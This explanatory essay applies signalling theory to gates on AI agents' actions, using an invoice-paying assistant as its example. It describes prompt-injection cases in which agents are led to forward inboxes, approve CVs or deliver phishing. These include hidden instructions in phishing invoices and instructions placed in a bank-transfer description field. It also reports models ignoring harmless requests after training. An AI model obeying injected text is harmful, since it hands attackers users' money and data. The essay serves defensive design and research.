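# Choosing behavioural triggers for AI systems that adversaries cannot cheaply fake

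## What a trigger is, and why an attacker would fake one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, search records and handle mail. Some of these actions are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or refusing a customer's valid claim. Before such an action, the system has to decide whether to go ahead, and it can base that decision only on what it observes, which for a language model is mostly text.

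A *cue* is any observable feature of an input or situation that a system can base a decision on. The *trigger* is the cue, or combination of cues, that switches the system's behaviour, for example from declining to pay to paying. The *gate* is the mechanism that detects the trigger and allows or blocks the action; it may be the model itself, a second model, ordinary code or a person. Anyone who profits from the action has a reason to produce the trigger even when they have no right to it, and the *forging cost* is what they need to do so. If an agent pays whenever an email contains the word "approved", the forging cost is the effort of typing that word in an email.

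A *signal* is a cue that exists because a sender wants somebody to read it. The word "urgent" in a subject line is a signal, while the hour at which the email arrived is usually only a cue. Under attack, such cues soon become signals too. Once fraudsters learn that a filter treats mail sent at three in the morning as suspicious, they schedule theirs for office hours.

### How an agent reads and acts

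A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence is its only input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a single continuous stream that holds the standing instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, any web pages the agent has fetched and the model's own reasoning.

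The application divides the stream with markers that name the source of each stretch of text. This labelled source is the text's *role*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five message roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the firm that built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program sends back. Researchers often fold the developer's instructions into the system role. The application, not the model, sets each message's role, and a developer may even submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote. A role label is therefore only as accurate as the application's record of where the text came from.

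A model only produces text, so an agent needs tools to make a payment. Tools are programs that the model can request by name. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The application sends the model the conversation, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application's code runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

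A gate can use the gap between the model's request for an action and the action itself. In that gap, ordinary code can compare a payee with a list, or hold a payment until somebody approves it, whatever the model has written. There is no such gap for tools that the provider runs on its own servers. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the application usually sees the call only after the search has finished.

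### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives its finance manager an email assistant with one tool for reading messages in the accounts inbox, one for paying invoices, and one for sending refusals. The developers' system message tells the model to pay invoices from approved suppliers and decline the rest. The manager asks it to deal with the morning's invoices. The model requests the first email, and the application fetches it and adds its text to the stream under the label "tool". A supplier, or somebody posing as one, wrote that text, and the model must now propose a payment or a refusal.

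Criminals already send phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants, and *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found examples. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign even closer to the invoice assistant example. On October 22, 2026, the security company Sublime Security observed fraudulent invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. The senders posed as the target company's own founders or chief executives, invented earlier correspondence to give the request a history, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These details were aimed at the human reader, but the emails also contained hidden text with instructions for any agent that summarised or acted on them.

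The gate in front of the payment tool can fail in two ways. It can pay a forged invoice, which is a *false acceptance*, or refuse a valid one, which is a *false refusal*. Designers can eliminate one error by paying every invoice or none, but reducing both together is hard, and strict wording in the system message may not do it. Statisticians separate a judge's response bias (how readily it answers yes) from its discriminability (how well it tells the two kinds of case apart). According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system messages mainly change the bias. If that carries over from safety refusals to payments, a stricter system message would make the assistant pay fewer forged invoices but refuse more valid ones, and would hardly improve its ability to tell them apart.

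### Prompt injection

The hidden text in those emails is an attempt at *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the attack direct when the application's user types the instruction, and indirect when the instruction arrives in third-party material such as a web page. In the paper's opening example, an email assistant reads a message that proposes a meeting at ten and then includes an instruction to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, and the assistant starts forwarding the emails.

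SQL injection, an older attack on databases, looks much the same: the attacker types a command into a field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which passes the value separately so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no such separation to enforce, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Engineers can make this attack harder, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning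 that it has privileges which an outsider with none can get it to use.

An assistant cannot rely on wording alone to decide whether to follow an instruction, because the same words can be an order from one speaker and not from another. "Pay invoice 114 today" is an order when the finance manager types it, but in the body of an email it only shows what the sender wants. Ye and colleagues give the example of a transfer request that is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger. They also distinguish two ways a model might resist an injected command. It might recognise that the text came from a tool and disregard any orders in it, however the attacker phrased them, or it might match the wording to attacks it met in training. The second method does just as well on a test made of familiar attacks, but fails when an attacker finds a new phrasing. Their evidence suggests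 that current models rely on the second method and infer the speaker largely from how the text sounds.

People do this sort of recognition all day. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* opens with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No worker hands over the money, because the worker knows what a customer may ask for and sees that this is a customer. A model, by contrast, gets its trusted commands and its untrusted inputs through the same channel. People can be fooled too. The same essay describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, said he was a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff. Those managers had the right idea about whose orders count, but the cue they used to identify the caller was very easy to fake.

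### The instruction hierarchy

AI companies intend to defend against all this by ranking the sources of a model's instructions. Wallace and colleagues, then at OpenAI, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking with the system message at the top, the user below it and tool results at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

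They trained the model to follow the hierarchy using two kinds of example. For lower-ranking instructions that fit with higher-ranking ones, they split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that do not fit, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. The first kind is meant to reduce false refusals, since a model that never followed anything in a low-ranking message would be safe from injection but nearly useless. Even so, the trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

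OpenAI's current order, as set out in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the research paper behind that announcement, write the rule down exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the $i$-th role, counting from the top, would accept. Then

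$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i, & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each role in turn narrows the set of possible responses, but the rule discards any demand that would leave none. For the invoice assistant, the system message limits the responses to those that pay only approved suppliers, and the manager limits them further to this morning's invoices. If an email demands payment to an unknown company, none of the remaining responses would meet that demand, so the rule discards it.

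Suppose the email carries an approved supplier's name and mentions that the supplier has changed banks. No higher-ranked instruction forbids a new account number, so the formula, read literally, lets the request through. The *Model Spec* is stricter, since it gives tool output no authority by default. But it also allows a user to delegate authority to tool output, and a manager who says "deal with the morning's invoices" has arguably done that. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask when the user might have intended an instruction but following it could have serious side effects. That is sensible advice for a case the ranking doesn't settle. The ranking resolves conflicts between speakers, and a fraudster with a plausible invoice and a new account number doesn't need to create a conflict.

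The other limit is that following the hierarchy is a trained habit, and nothing else enforces it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, against a second model that kept revising its attacks based on GPT-5-Mini's answers. When human testers then attacked the trained model, adapting as they went, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before the training. It still failed about one time in eight. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), in such a failure the model internally gives too much weight to the lower-ranking request and so follows it.

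Guo and colleagues measured false refusals separately, which is good practice for any gate. They took tasks in which the model had to keep a secret, changed the higher-ranking instruction so that the information was no longer secret, and counted refusals as failures. The pass rate rose from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in the training data and fell from 91% to 90% on a similar test made from another dataset, so the added robustness did not come from refusing more.

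### Who can write to this cue?

David C relays a design rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can send an email, so the rule, applied strictly, takes the payment tool away from the invoice assistant as soon as it opens the inbox. To get the tool back, the assistant needs another cue that a stranger cannot supply, and the first question about any candidate is who can write to it.

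| Cue | Who can write to it | What an outsider needs to forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message | Anyone who can send an email | An email address |
| Role label | The application | A fault in the application, or text that passes for another role |
| Password | Anyone who knows it | One leak |
| Cryptographic signature | Whoever holds the private key | The key, or access to the machine that signs |
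| Sender's verified identity | The mail system, for whoever controls the account | A hijacked account |
| A person's click | Someone logged in to the approval screen | That person's session, or that person's mistake |

Even a trusted record can contain text written by an outsider. In a bank's transaction records, the bank writes the date and the amount, but the sender writes the description. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, exploited this at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer account €0.02 and put instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer next asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description, and the bank's own app could then deliver a personalised phishing message. A designer therefore has to ask who can write each field of a record.

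The user role has the same weakness. A user may paste in an article without reading to the end, and an instruction at the bottom is then labelled as the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example of this, in which a pasted list of productivity tips has a postscript asking for a search of the user's email.

Two of the cues also have lookalikes that are easy to fake. Anybody can type the name and job title that people call an email signature, whereas only the holder of a secret key can compute a cryptographic signature, which is a number specific to that exact message. The display name beside an email address is also free text, so the senders of the $88,000 invoices could appear as chief executives. The identity that counts is the one the receiving mail system has checked. Even that check establishes only which account or domain sent the message, so a thief who has broken into a supplier's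 mailbox passes it.

A manager's click doesn't have to pass through the model's text stream. The approval screen can send it directly to the code that makes the payment, so nothing written in an email can fake it. Passwords, cryptographic signatures and verified sender identities can also bypass the text stream when ordinary code checks them. But the email's sender can still write much of what the manager reads before clicking, including the supplier's name, the reason for the payment and the new account number.

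## What keeps a signal honest

The manager at the approval screen has the same problem as the assistant. Both must act on a message without knowing whether the sender is entitled to make the request, and some senders gain by pretending they are. Economists and biologists have studied such situations since the 1970s, and their models specify exactly when pretending brings no net gain.

### The separating condition

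Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants will be and sets wages by education instead. One group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not make applicants more productive, but it takes money, time and effort. The total cost of $y$ units of education is $y$ for the less productive group and only $y/2$ for the more productive group.

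The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. Study beyond $y^*$ earns nothing extra, and neither does study that falls short of it, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly $y^*$. The less productive group stays away if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive group studies if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

For example, at $y^* = 1.5$, studying would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive one with 1.25 instead of 1. Education then reveals productivity perfectly, even though the applicants learned nothing from it.

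The same reasoning applies to any gate. Let $B$ be what a sender gains from acceptance and $C$ what the signal costs that sender, with $h$ for honest senders and $i$ for impostors. The signal separates the two when

$$B_h > C_h \quad \text{and} \quad B_i < C_i.$$

A signal stays honest only if it costs honest senders less than they gain from acceptance and costs impostors more than they gain. In Spence's example, both groups gain 1. If a unit of education costs the less productive group $a_1$ and the more productive group $a_2$, the threshold has to lie between $1/a_1$ and $1/a_2$, so no threshold works when the costs are equal. Spence also describes an outcome in which everybody buys the education and the employer learns nothing from it, but nobody stops because anyone without it would get the lowest wage.

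Whether a signal is hard enough to fake depends on how much a faker would gain from having it accepted. Suppose the invoice assistant accepts a new bank account only after the supplier has confirmed it through a password-protected supplier portal. Confirming costs the real supplier about $2 in staff time, while a fraudster would have to spend $2,000 to break into the supplier's portal account first. This requirement would deter fraud on a $1,500 invoice, because the break-in would cost more than the invoice is worth. It wouldn't on an $88,000 invoice, because the fraudster would still make a large profit.

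Raising the threshold within Spence's range gains the employer nothing. The more productive group nets 1.45 when the threshold $y^*$ is 1.1 and only 1.05 when it is 1.9, yet the employer sorts applicants equally well in both cases. If a proof already costs fraudsters more than they could gain, making suppliers do it twice is wasteful. There may also be no usable proof within the range. Spence notes that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the groups and three would cost the more productive group more than they gained.

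The employer in Spence's model also learns, some time after hiring, how productive each person is, and revises wages if education turns out not to predict productivity. A company that pays invoices can correct itself this way only if somebody discovers which of the paid invoices were forged.

### Handicaps

The biologist Zahavi (1975) asked in *Mate Selection* why peahens should prefer males whose long, brilliant tails attract predators and make escape harder. Zahavi proposed that the tail is a test. A male that has grown one and survived has shown that he can bear the burden, so a female that chooses the longest tail chooses among the best males. An equally good male without the tail would be a better mate, but she has no way to recognise him. Males of any quality could carry a harmless marker, but Zahavi argued that a burdensome one excludes bluff. A signal that is supposedly honest because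 of the burden it imposes is called a *handicap signal*.

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled this idea mathematically. A male has a quality $q$ that females cannot see, and they infer a quality $p$ from his level of advertising $a$. His fitness is $w(a, p, q)$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rates at which it changes with $a$ and $p$. Grafen assumes that advertising more lowers fitness ($w_1 < 0$), that being judged better raises it ($w_2 > 0$), and that the loss relative to the gain, $-w_1/w_2$, is smaller for males of higher quality. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, there is a stable state in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. Grafen also proved a converse, that if such a stable state exists, advertising must lower fitness, and lower it more for worse males.

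In one of Grafen's examples, a male of quality $q$ who advertises at level $a$ survives with probability $q^a$, where $a$ is at least 1. Suppose a strong male has $q = 0.8$, a weak one has $q = 0.4$, and raising $a$ from 1 to 2 doubles a male's number of mates. The strong male's chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but with twice the mates his expected success rises from 0.8 to 1.28. The weak male's chance of survival falls from 0.4 to 0.16, so even with twice the mates his expected success drops from 0.4 to 0.32, and he does better not to advertise.

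Grafen's model produces perfect honesty because the signal burdens a sender less the higher its quality. In nature, the signal burdens some senders unusually little, so honesty holds only on average. For instance, some edible species have the bright colours by which predators recognise nasty ones. A *mimic* is a sender that copies another kind of sender's signal to get the receiver's response. Grafen describes such cheats as imposing a tax on the meaning of the signal, but predators go on avoiding bright prey as long as most of it is nasty.

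Grafen also discusses bluffing, in which a sender looks for signals that the receiver thinks are costly but that are less costly for a reason only the sender knows. Language models have made this easy with text. A long, courteous letter that mentions last month's order used to suggest that somebody had spent an hour on it, but a fraudster can now generate a thousand of them in that time.

### Does the honest sender have to pay?

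The handicap principle became the most common textbook explanation of honest signals. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it is wrong and trace how biologists came to accept it anyway. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, criticise it again and propose a replacement. They mainly argue that Zahavi and Grafen confused what an honest sender gives up with what a cheat would have to give up, and that only what the cheat would have to give up keeps signals honest.

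Spence's example already allows for this. At $y^* = 1.5$, education costs the productive applicants 0.75, but the condition requires only that it cost them less than 1. Their cost could be zero, or even negative if they enjoyed studying, and education would still separate the groups as long as it cost the others more than 1. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version by expanding the sender's fitness as a series around the honest level of signalling. Honesty constrains the slope and curvature there, which describe what a sender would gain or lose by exaggerating a little. It does not constrain the total cost, so an honest signal can be very costly, cost nothing, or benefit the sender even before the receiver responds.

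A high cost isn't sufficient either, since one that falls equally on everybody deters honest senders along with cheats. The critics therefore prefer to speak of trade-offs, in which one quantity can grow only if another shrinks. In the example, the weak male stays honest because he would lose more in survival than he would gain in mates. On this reading, the strong male wastes nothing, because he gains more than he gives up. Signals can also stay honest when honest senders gain more from acceptance than cheats would.

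Számadó and colleagues find no unambiguous case of an animal signal that is honest because it is wasteful. They list studies of peacocks' trains, deer antlers and begging chicks that failed to support the handicap principle, and they read a well-known experiment on widowbird tail lengths as showing that a long tail is a net benefit to the bird. The reviewers are the principle's leading opponents, but they allow that a narrower prediction, that increasing a signal harms bad senders more than good ones, has some support.

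Defenders of the theory reply that it was always about the cost to cheats. In a 2014 passage that Számadó and colleagues quote, Biernaskie and colleagues called "the potential cost of faking a dishonest signal" the theory's fundamental aspect, and they applied the theory to signals that cost honest senders very little. Grafen's paper partly supports them, because he counts the fight that a bluffer risks as a cost of making a threat, even if the threat itself is free. But Grafen also wrote that persuasive signalling necessarily involves waste, and the 2023 proof contradicts that. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "handicap".

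Which side is right hardly matters to the designer of a gate, because both agree that honesty depends on what a cheat would lose by faking the signal. A good signal is easy for people entitled to the action to produce and hard for impostors. Asking every supplier for a 500-word justification gets this backwards, because writing one takes an honest supplier an afternoon, while a fraudster with a language model can produce one at once. A cryptographic signature works better because the holder of the key can produce it in a fraction of a second, while anyone else has to steal the key.

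### Index signals

Some signals are hard to fake because of how they come about. An *index signal* is causally tied to the quality it shows. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper developed this idea, and Grafen discusses a close relative that Maynard Smith named the "revealing handicap". It is hard to judge athletes' fitness while they lounge in a dressing room and much easier once they run a race. Running may be tiring, but the effort isn't what makes the result informative. A slow runner simply cannot produce a fast time. (Spence uses "index" differently, for attributes such as age that an applicant cannot choose to change.)

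An antelope fleeing from a lion may leap high into the air. Grafen offers this as a possible handicap, because jumping too high slows the escape, and adds that nobody can settle such questions by reasoning alone. The leap can also serve as an index, since its height depends on the strength of the antelope's legs. It is a handicap if weak antelopes could leap as high but don't because the delay would be too dangerous, and an index if their legs aren't strong enough.

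Even a leap that no weak antelope could manage might mislead the lion. The lion needs to know whether the antelope would outrun it, but a leap only shows how strong the antelope's legs are at that moment. An antelope with strong legs and poor stamina would look uncatchable and then tire. A company makes the same mistake when it treats a valid login as proof that a supplier wants its bank details changed. The login only shows that somebody had the supplier's password.

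An impostor can also reproduce an index by some other means. Worms wriggle by nature, and fish that eat worms respond to the wriggle. The anglerfish carries a lure that looks like a wriggling worm, and it eats the fish that approach. Grafen points out that the worm's wriggle is only a cue, not a signal, since the worm gains nothing when a predator finds it. But a receiver can make the fish's mistake with an index signal too, by assuming that nothing else can produce a trait that every worm has. A familiar voice on the telephone was good evidence of who was speaking until software could imitate it.

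Számadó and colleagues argue that indices depend on trade-offs too. For example, an antelope could grow stronger legs by putting more of its food into muscle, but it would have less for everything else. Similarly, Spence observes that loan applicants could buy a house just to look creditworthy, but the house would cost far more than the deception would earn them. Lenders can therefore treat home ownership as though applicants had no control over it. By the same logic, an index that is safe to rely on for small payments may become worth forging for a large one.

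### Conventional signals

A *conventional signal* has an arbitrary form. The word "approved", for example, means approval only because its users agree that it does. Such a signal stays honest only through shared interests, checking or punishment.

When signallers and receivers share the same interests, signals can be clear and easy to produce. Grafen gives the example of worker honeybees whose queen has mated only once. They have no conflict of interest, and signal to each other about the hive's temperature, the location of food and attacks on the hive. If the queen has mated with several males, the workers belong to different family lines and may use the same signals to manipulate one another. Similarly, a company's internal "urgent" label stops being reliable once outsiders can attach it to their own requests.

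Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, which Grafen summarises, shows how checking can keep a costless signal honest between rivals. Two animals want the same resource, and each knows only its own strength. Each first signals "strong" or "weak". If the signals differ, the weak animal flees. If they match, the animals fight, and a strong animal attacks an opponent that signalled "strong" without waiting to see whether it runs.

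Whether a weak animal gains by bluffing depends on how many of its opponents are strong. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and a fight between two weak animals lowers each one's payoff by 1. With an even chance of winning, an honest weak animal can expect $4/2 - 1 = 1$ against another weak one, and it gets 0 by fleeing from a strong one. If it bluffs, a weak opponent runs and leaves it the whole 4, a gain of 3 over honesty, but a strong opponent attacks and inflicts an injury worth $-5$. When half the population is strong, bluffing changes the weak animal's expected payoff by $\tfrac{1}{2}(3) - \tfrac{1}{2}(5) = -1$, so it should stay honest. When only a quarter is strong, the change is $\tfrac{3}{4}(3) - \tfrac{1}{4}(5) = +1$, so it should bluff. The signal takes nothing from honest animals in either case, and it stays honest only while bluffers meet enough opponents that test their claim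 to be strong.

A company can do the same calculation for audits. Suppose it investigates a share $d$ of requests before paying, always recognises a forgery when it investigates, and can impose a penalty $F$ on the forger. An impostor who stands to gain $G$ expects $(1-d)G - dF$, and this is negative when

$$F > \frac{1-d}{d}\,G.$$

If the company checks one request in ten, the penalty $F$ has to exceed nine times the gain. An established supplier may well have that much to lose in future orders and legal liability. Somebody with a throwaway email address has nothing to lose, so $F$ is close to zero. Spot checks won't deter such people unless each attempt is expensive, so the company has to check every request from a stranger.

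### Charging for email

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed fighting junk mail with a signal that was deliberately slow to compute. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient would accept the message only with the solution, called a *proof of work*, attached. The best-known version is Adam Back's hashcash. The sender's computer builds a string from the recipient's address, the time and a number, then puts it through a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. It keeps changing the number until the output begins with the required zeros. Finding such a string is slow, but checking it is fast. Since the string names one recipient and one time, a spammer cannot reuse it for other recipients.

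A given puzzle requires the same work from everyone, so it can separate legitimate senders from spammers only if legitimate senders benefit more from each message. That looked promising, because a person writing to a colleague presumably values the message at more than the fraction of a cent that a spammer earns from one advertisement.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton tested the idea in 2004 by working out how hard the puzzle would need to be. Using estimates for the middle of that year, they calculated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. Spammers sent about 47 billion a day in total, almost twice the volume of legitimate mail.

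Laurie and Clayton first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Advertisers were paying around 0.005 cents per message but had once paid as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that requiring a puzzle for each message could push the price back up. At 0.1 cents, a spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine to bring in $2. To keep a machine below that number, each puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds. A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average honest computer needs. But spammers would choose fast machines, and even with the fairest puzzles available, the fastest computers were four times as quick as the slowest. If the puzzles were hard enough to limit the fastest machines to 2,000 messages a day, the slowest could send only about eight times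 what the average honest computer needs.

Spammers also steal computing power by using viruses to take over other people's machines, which can then solve puzzles in the background without their owners noticing. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million such machines and aimed to cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail. Meeting that target would mean limiting each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average legitimate user's computer would then spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles for its 60 messages.

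On a machine that costs $1 a day, 346 seconds of work costs about 0.4 cents, four times what a message earns even at the higher price, so a spammer who bought computers would go out of business. But a spammer who steals them pays almost nothing, so $C_i$ in the separating condition is close to zero and no puzzle is hard enough to make a message unprofitable. The puzzle can only limit how many messages each stolen machine sends, and it limits honest machines just as much.

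Honest senders also vary widely. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages, 1.56% sent more than four times that number. Hourly limits would obstruct far more legitimate users than daily ones, because many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending mail, while a spammer's machines run all day. Spread over 24 hours, the 250-message limit is about 11 an hour, which would obstruct 13% of legitimate users, and the 2,000-message limit is 83 an hour, which would obstruct 5%. Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof of work would be plausible only if the work attackers can do and the work honest senders do differed by many orders of magnitude.

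Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that senders could solve a puzzle only for their first message to a new correspondent. Because much email passes between people who already know each other, honest users could then handle a much harder puzzle. Back added that the recipient should have to do something, such as reply, before the sender's later messages became exempt, or spammers would benefit from the exemption too. Online shops remained a problem because they write to many new customers, which makes them look much like spammers. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, agreed that such schemes might change the calculation but said they brought many complications. The paper had assessed proof of work alone, which could not be a complete solution.

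Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, made the work required to send a message depend on the sender's record, using figures from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper. A message normally requires 10 seconds of work, but after a filter flags one as spam, the sender's next 14 messages each require about 350. New senders also face the higher requirement until they have sent several legitimate messages. In a simulation where the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail, spammers averaged 349 seconds a message and honest senders 52. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, also proposed using existing spam filters to target the work at spam.

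Liu and Camp's scheme can tolerate a filter that misses a lot of spam, but not one that often flags honest mail. If the filter's verdicts are independent of each other, catching only 30% of spam would still make more than 99% of a spammer's messages require the harder puzzle, because at least one of the previous 14 would nearly always have been caught. But if the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest mail instead of 1%, about half of an honest sender's messages would require the harder puzzle, and the average puzzle time would rise to about three minutes. The filter now distinguishes spammers from honest senders and the puzzle serves only as a penalty, so in signalling theory's terms, the scheme relies on checking and punishment instead of cost.

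In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Clayton (2018) recalled that nobody had ever implemented Liu and Camp's proposal, because it lacked the simplicity of a message that carries its own proof. Clayton still thought that the original scheme would hardly reduce spam if honest senders could manage the work. A gate that requires computing time also makes stolen computing time more valuable, and Hallam-Baker (2018) added in the same thread that the requirement would have given spammers a further reason to break into computers.

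### From signals to triggers

Signalling theory gives a designer good questions to ask about a trigger, but software differs from animals and job applicants in ways that mostly favour the attacker. Unlike an antelope's strength, a password can be stolen, and it works as well for the thief as for its owner. Once one attacker has found a phrasing that fools a model, others can copy it without effort. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed to copy a forgery, which may be far less than the effort needed to create the first one.

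A signal that is honest on average is also less useful to a company than to a predator. A bird that passes up an edible insect because of its bright colours loses a meal, but a company that makes one large payment to a fraudster may lose more than it saved by handling a thousand honest invoices quickly. An automated attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

The models also assume a competent receiver. In Grafen's model, females see the level of advertising perfectly, and natural selection corrects a bad rule for interpreting it over generations. A language model may misread the signal. Prompt injection is worse, because it can give the model new instructions, while a false signal in Spence's and Grafen's models can only give the receiver a wrong belief about the sender.

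Some triggers fit more than one kind. A long trading record, for instance, is a handicap to the extent that it is expensive to build, and an index to the extent that only real trading produces it. The table gives the closest match for each trigger.

| Kind of signal | Candidate trigger | What could keep it honest | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handicap | A fee or puzzle for each request | Faking costs more than acceptance is worth | Attackers can pay with stolen money or computing time |
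| Handicap | A long record of completed orders | Honest suppliers build it in the course of business, while an impostor would have to trade for years | A thief can take over an established account |
| Index | A valid cryptographic signature | Only the secret key produces it | It shows that somebody used the key, which may be stolen |
| Index | An answer from a telephone number already on file | Only someone who controls the line can answer | An attacker may hijack the line or deceive whoever answers |
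| Index, in appearance | A familiar writing style | Supposedly, the author's habits | A language model can reproduce the style without the author |
| Conventional | A password | The people who know it keep it secret | After one leak, anyone can use it at no cost |
| Conventional | The word "approved", a job title or a stated purpose | Somebody checks it against a separate record, or punishes false claims | Anonymous senders escape punishment, so every claim needs a check |
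| Conventional | A role label | The application assigns it according to where the text came from | The model may treat text that merely sounds like a trusted role as if it had that role |

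## How much proof an action needs

Whether a trigger is strong enough depends on what it unlocks. A break-in at the supplier portal that costs an attacker $2,000 is profitable if it gets a large invoice paid, but not a small one. The place to start is a list of the actions the system can take, with the estimated financial cost of wrongly taking each one and of wrongly withholding it.

For the invoice assistant, paying a forged invoice loses the money, and refusing a valid one may incur a late fee or, at worst, lose a supplier. But most gates can also hold a request and ask a person. If a clerk reviews every invoice the assistant does not pay, a false refusal costs only the clerk's time. Suppose that time costs $4.40 an invoice, the clerk never makes a mistake, and the invoice is for $88,000.

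### The threshold rule

Let $V$ be what the company gains by acting on an honest request instead of holding it, and $L$ what it loses by acting on a malicious one. If the request is honest with probability $p$, acting is worthwhile on average when $pV > (1-p)L$, which is the same as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{V}.$$

The left side is the odds that the request is honest. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a cue on those odds:

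$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{malicious})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the cue's *likelihood ratio*. The gate should act only if the posterior odds exceed the loss from a wrong action divided by the value of a right one. Here that threshold is $88,000 / 4.40$, or 20,000.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, so the prior odds that a request is honest are 999 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of honest senders show a particular cue. The table gives the odds that a request showing this cue is honest.

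| Malicious requests | Attackers who can show the cue | Odds that the request is honest | Pay at a ratio of 20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 94,900 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | About 19,000 to 1 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | About 949 to 1 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | About 9,400 to 1 | No |

For every 1,000 requests, the assistant would pay about 949 honest invoices and save about $4,180 in clerk's time. If 1% of attackers can show the cue, forged invoices cost an average of $880, and the company comes out ahead. If every attacker can show it, forged invoices cost an average of $88,000. The cue and how often honest suppliers show it are the same in both cases, so the difference in losses comes entirely from how many attackers can copy the cue.

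In the second row, the gate should stop paying once slightly under 5% of attackers can show the cue. A designer can rarely measure that share so precisely, because a test only puts bounds on it. The rule also treats every dollar as equally important, so a firm that would go bankrupt from a single $88,000 loss should enter a larger figure for $L$.

A cue that appears equally often in honest and malicious requests has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no threshold can make it useful. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) found this problem with rules that block an agent's actions by their wording. A command that sends out routine monitoring data can look just like one that sends out stolen data. Extra rules for cloud software raised overall accuracy on a set of realistic actions from 48% to 56%, but left accuracy unchanged in three categories where intent mattered most, including database access. Language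 models that judged each action in context, using details such as the data's destination, reached about 84% on the same set. Yang used a curated set of actions, not live traffic, so the percentages may not carry over to a working system.

### Guards and predators

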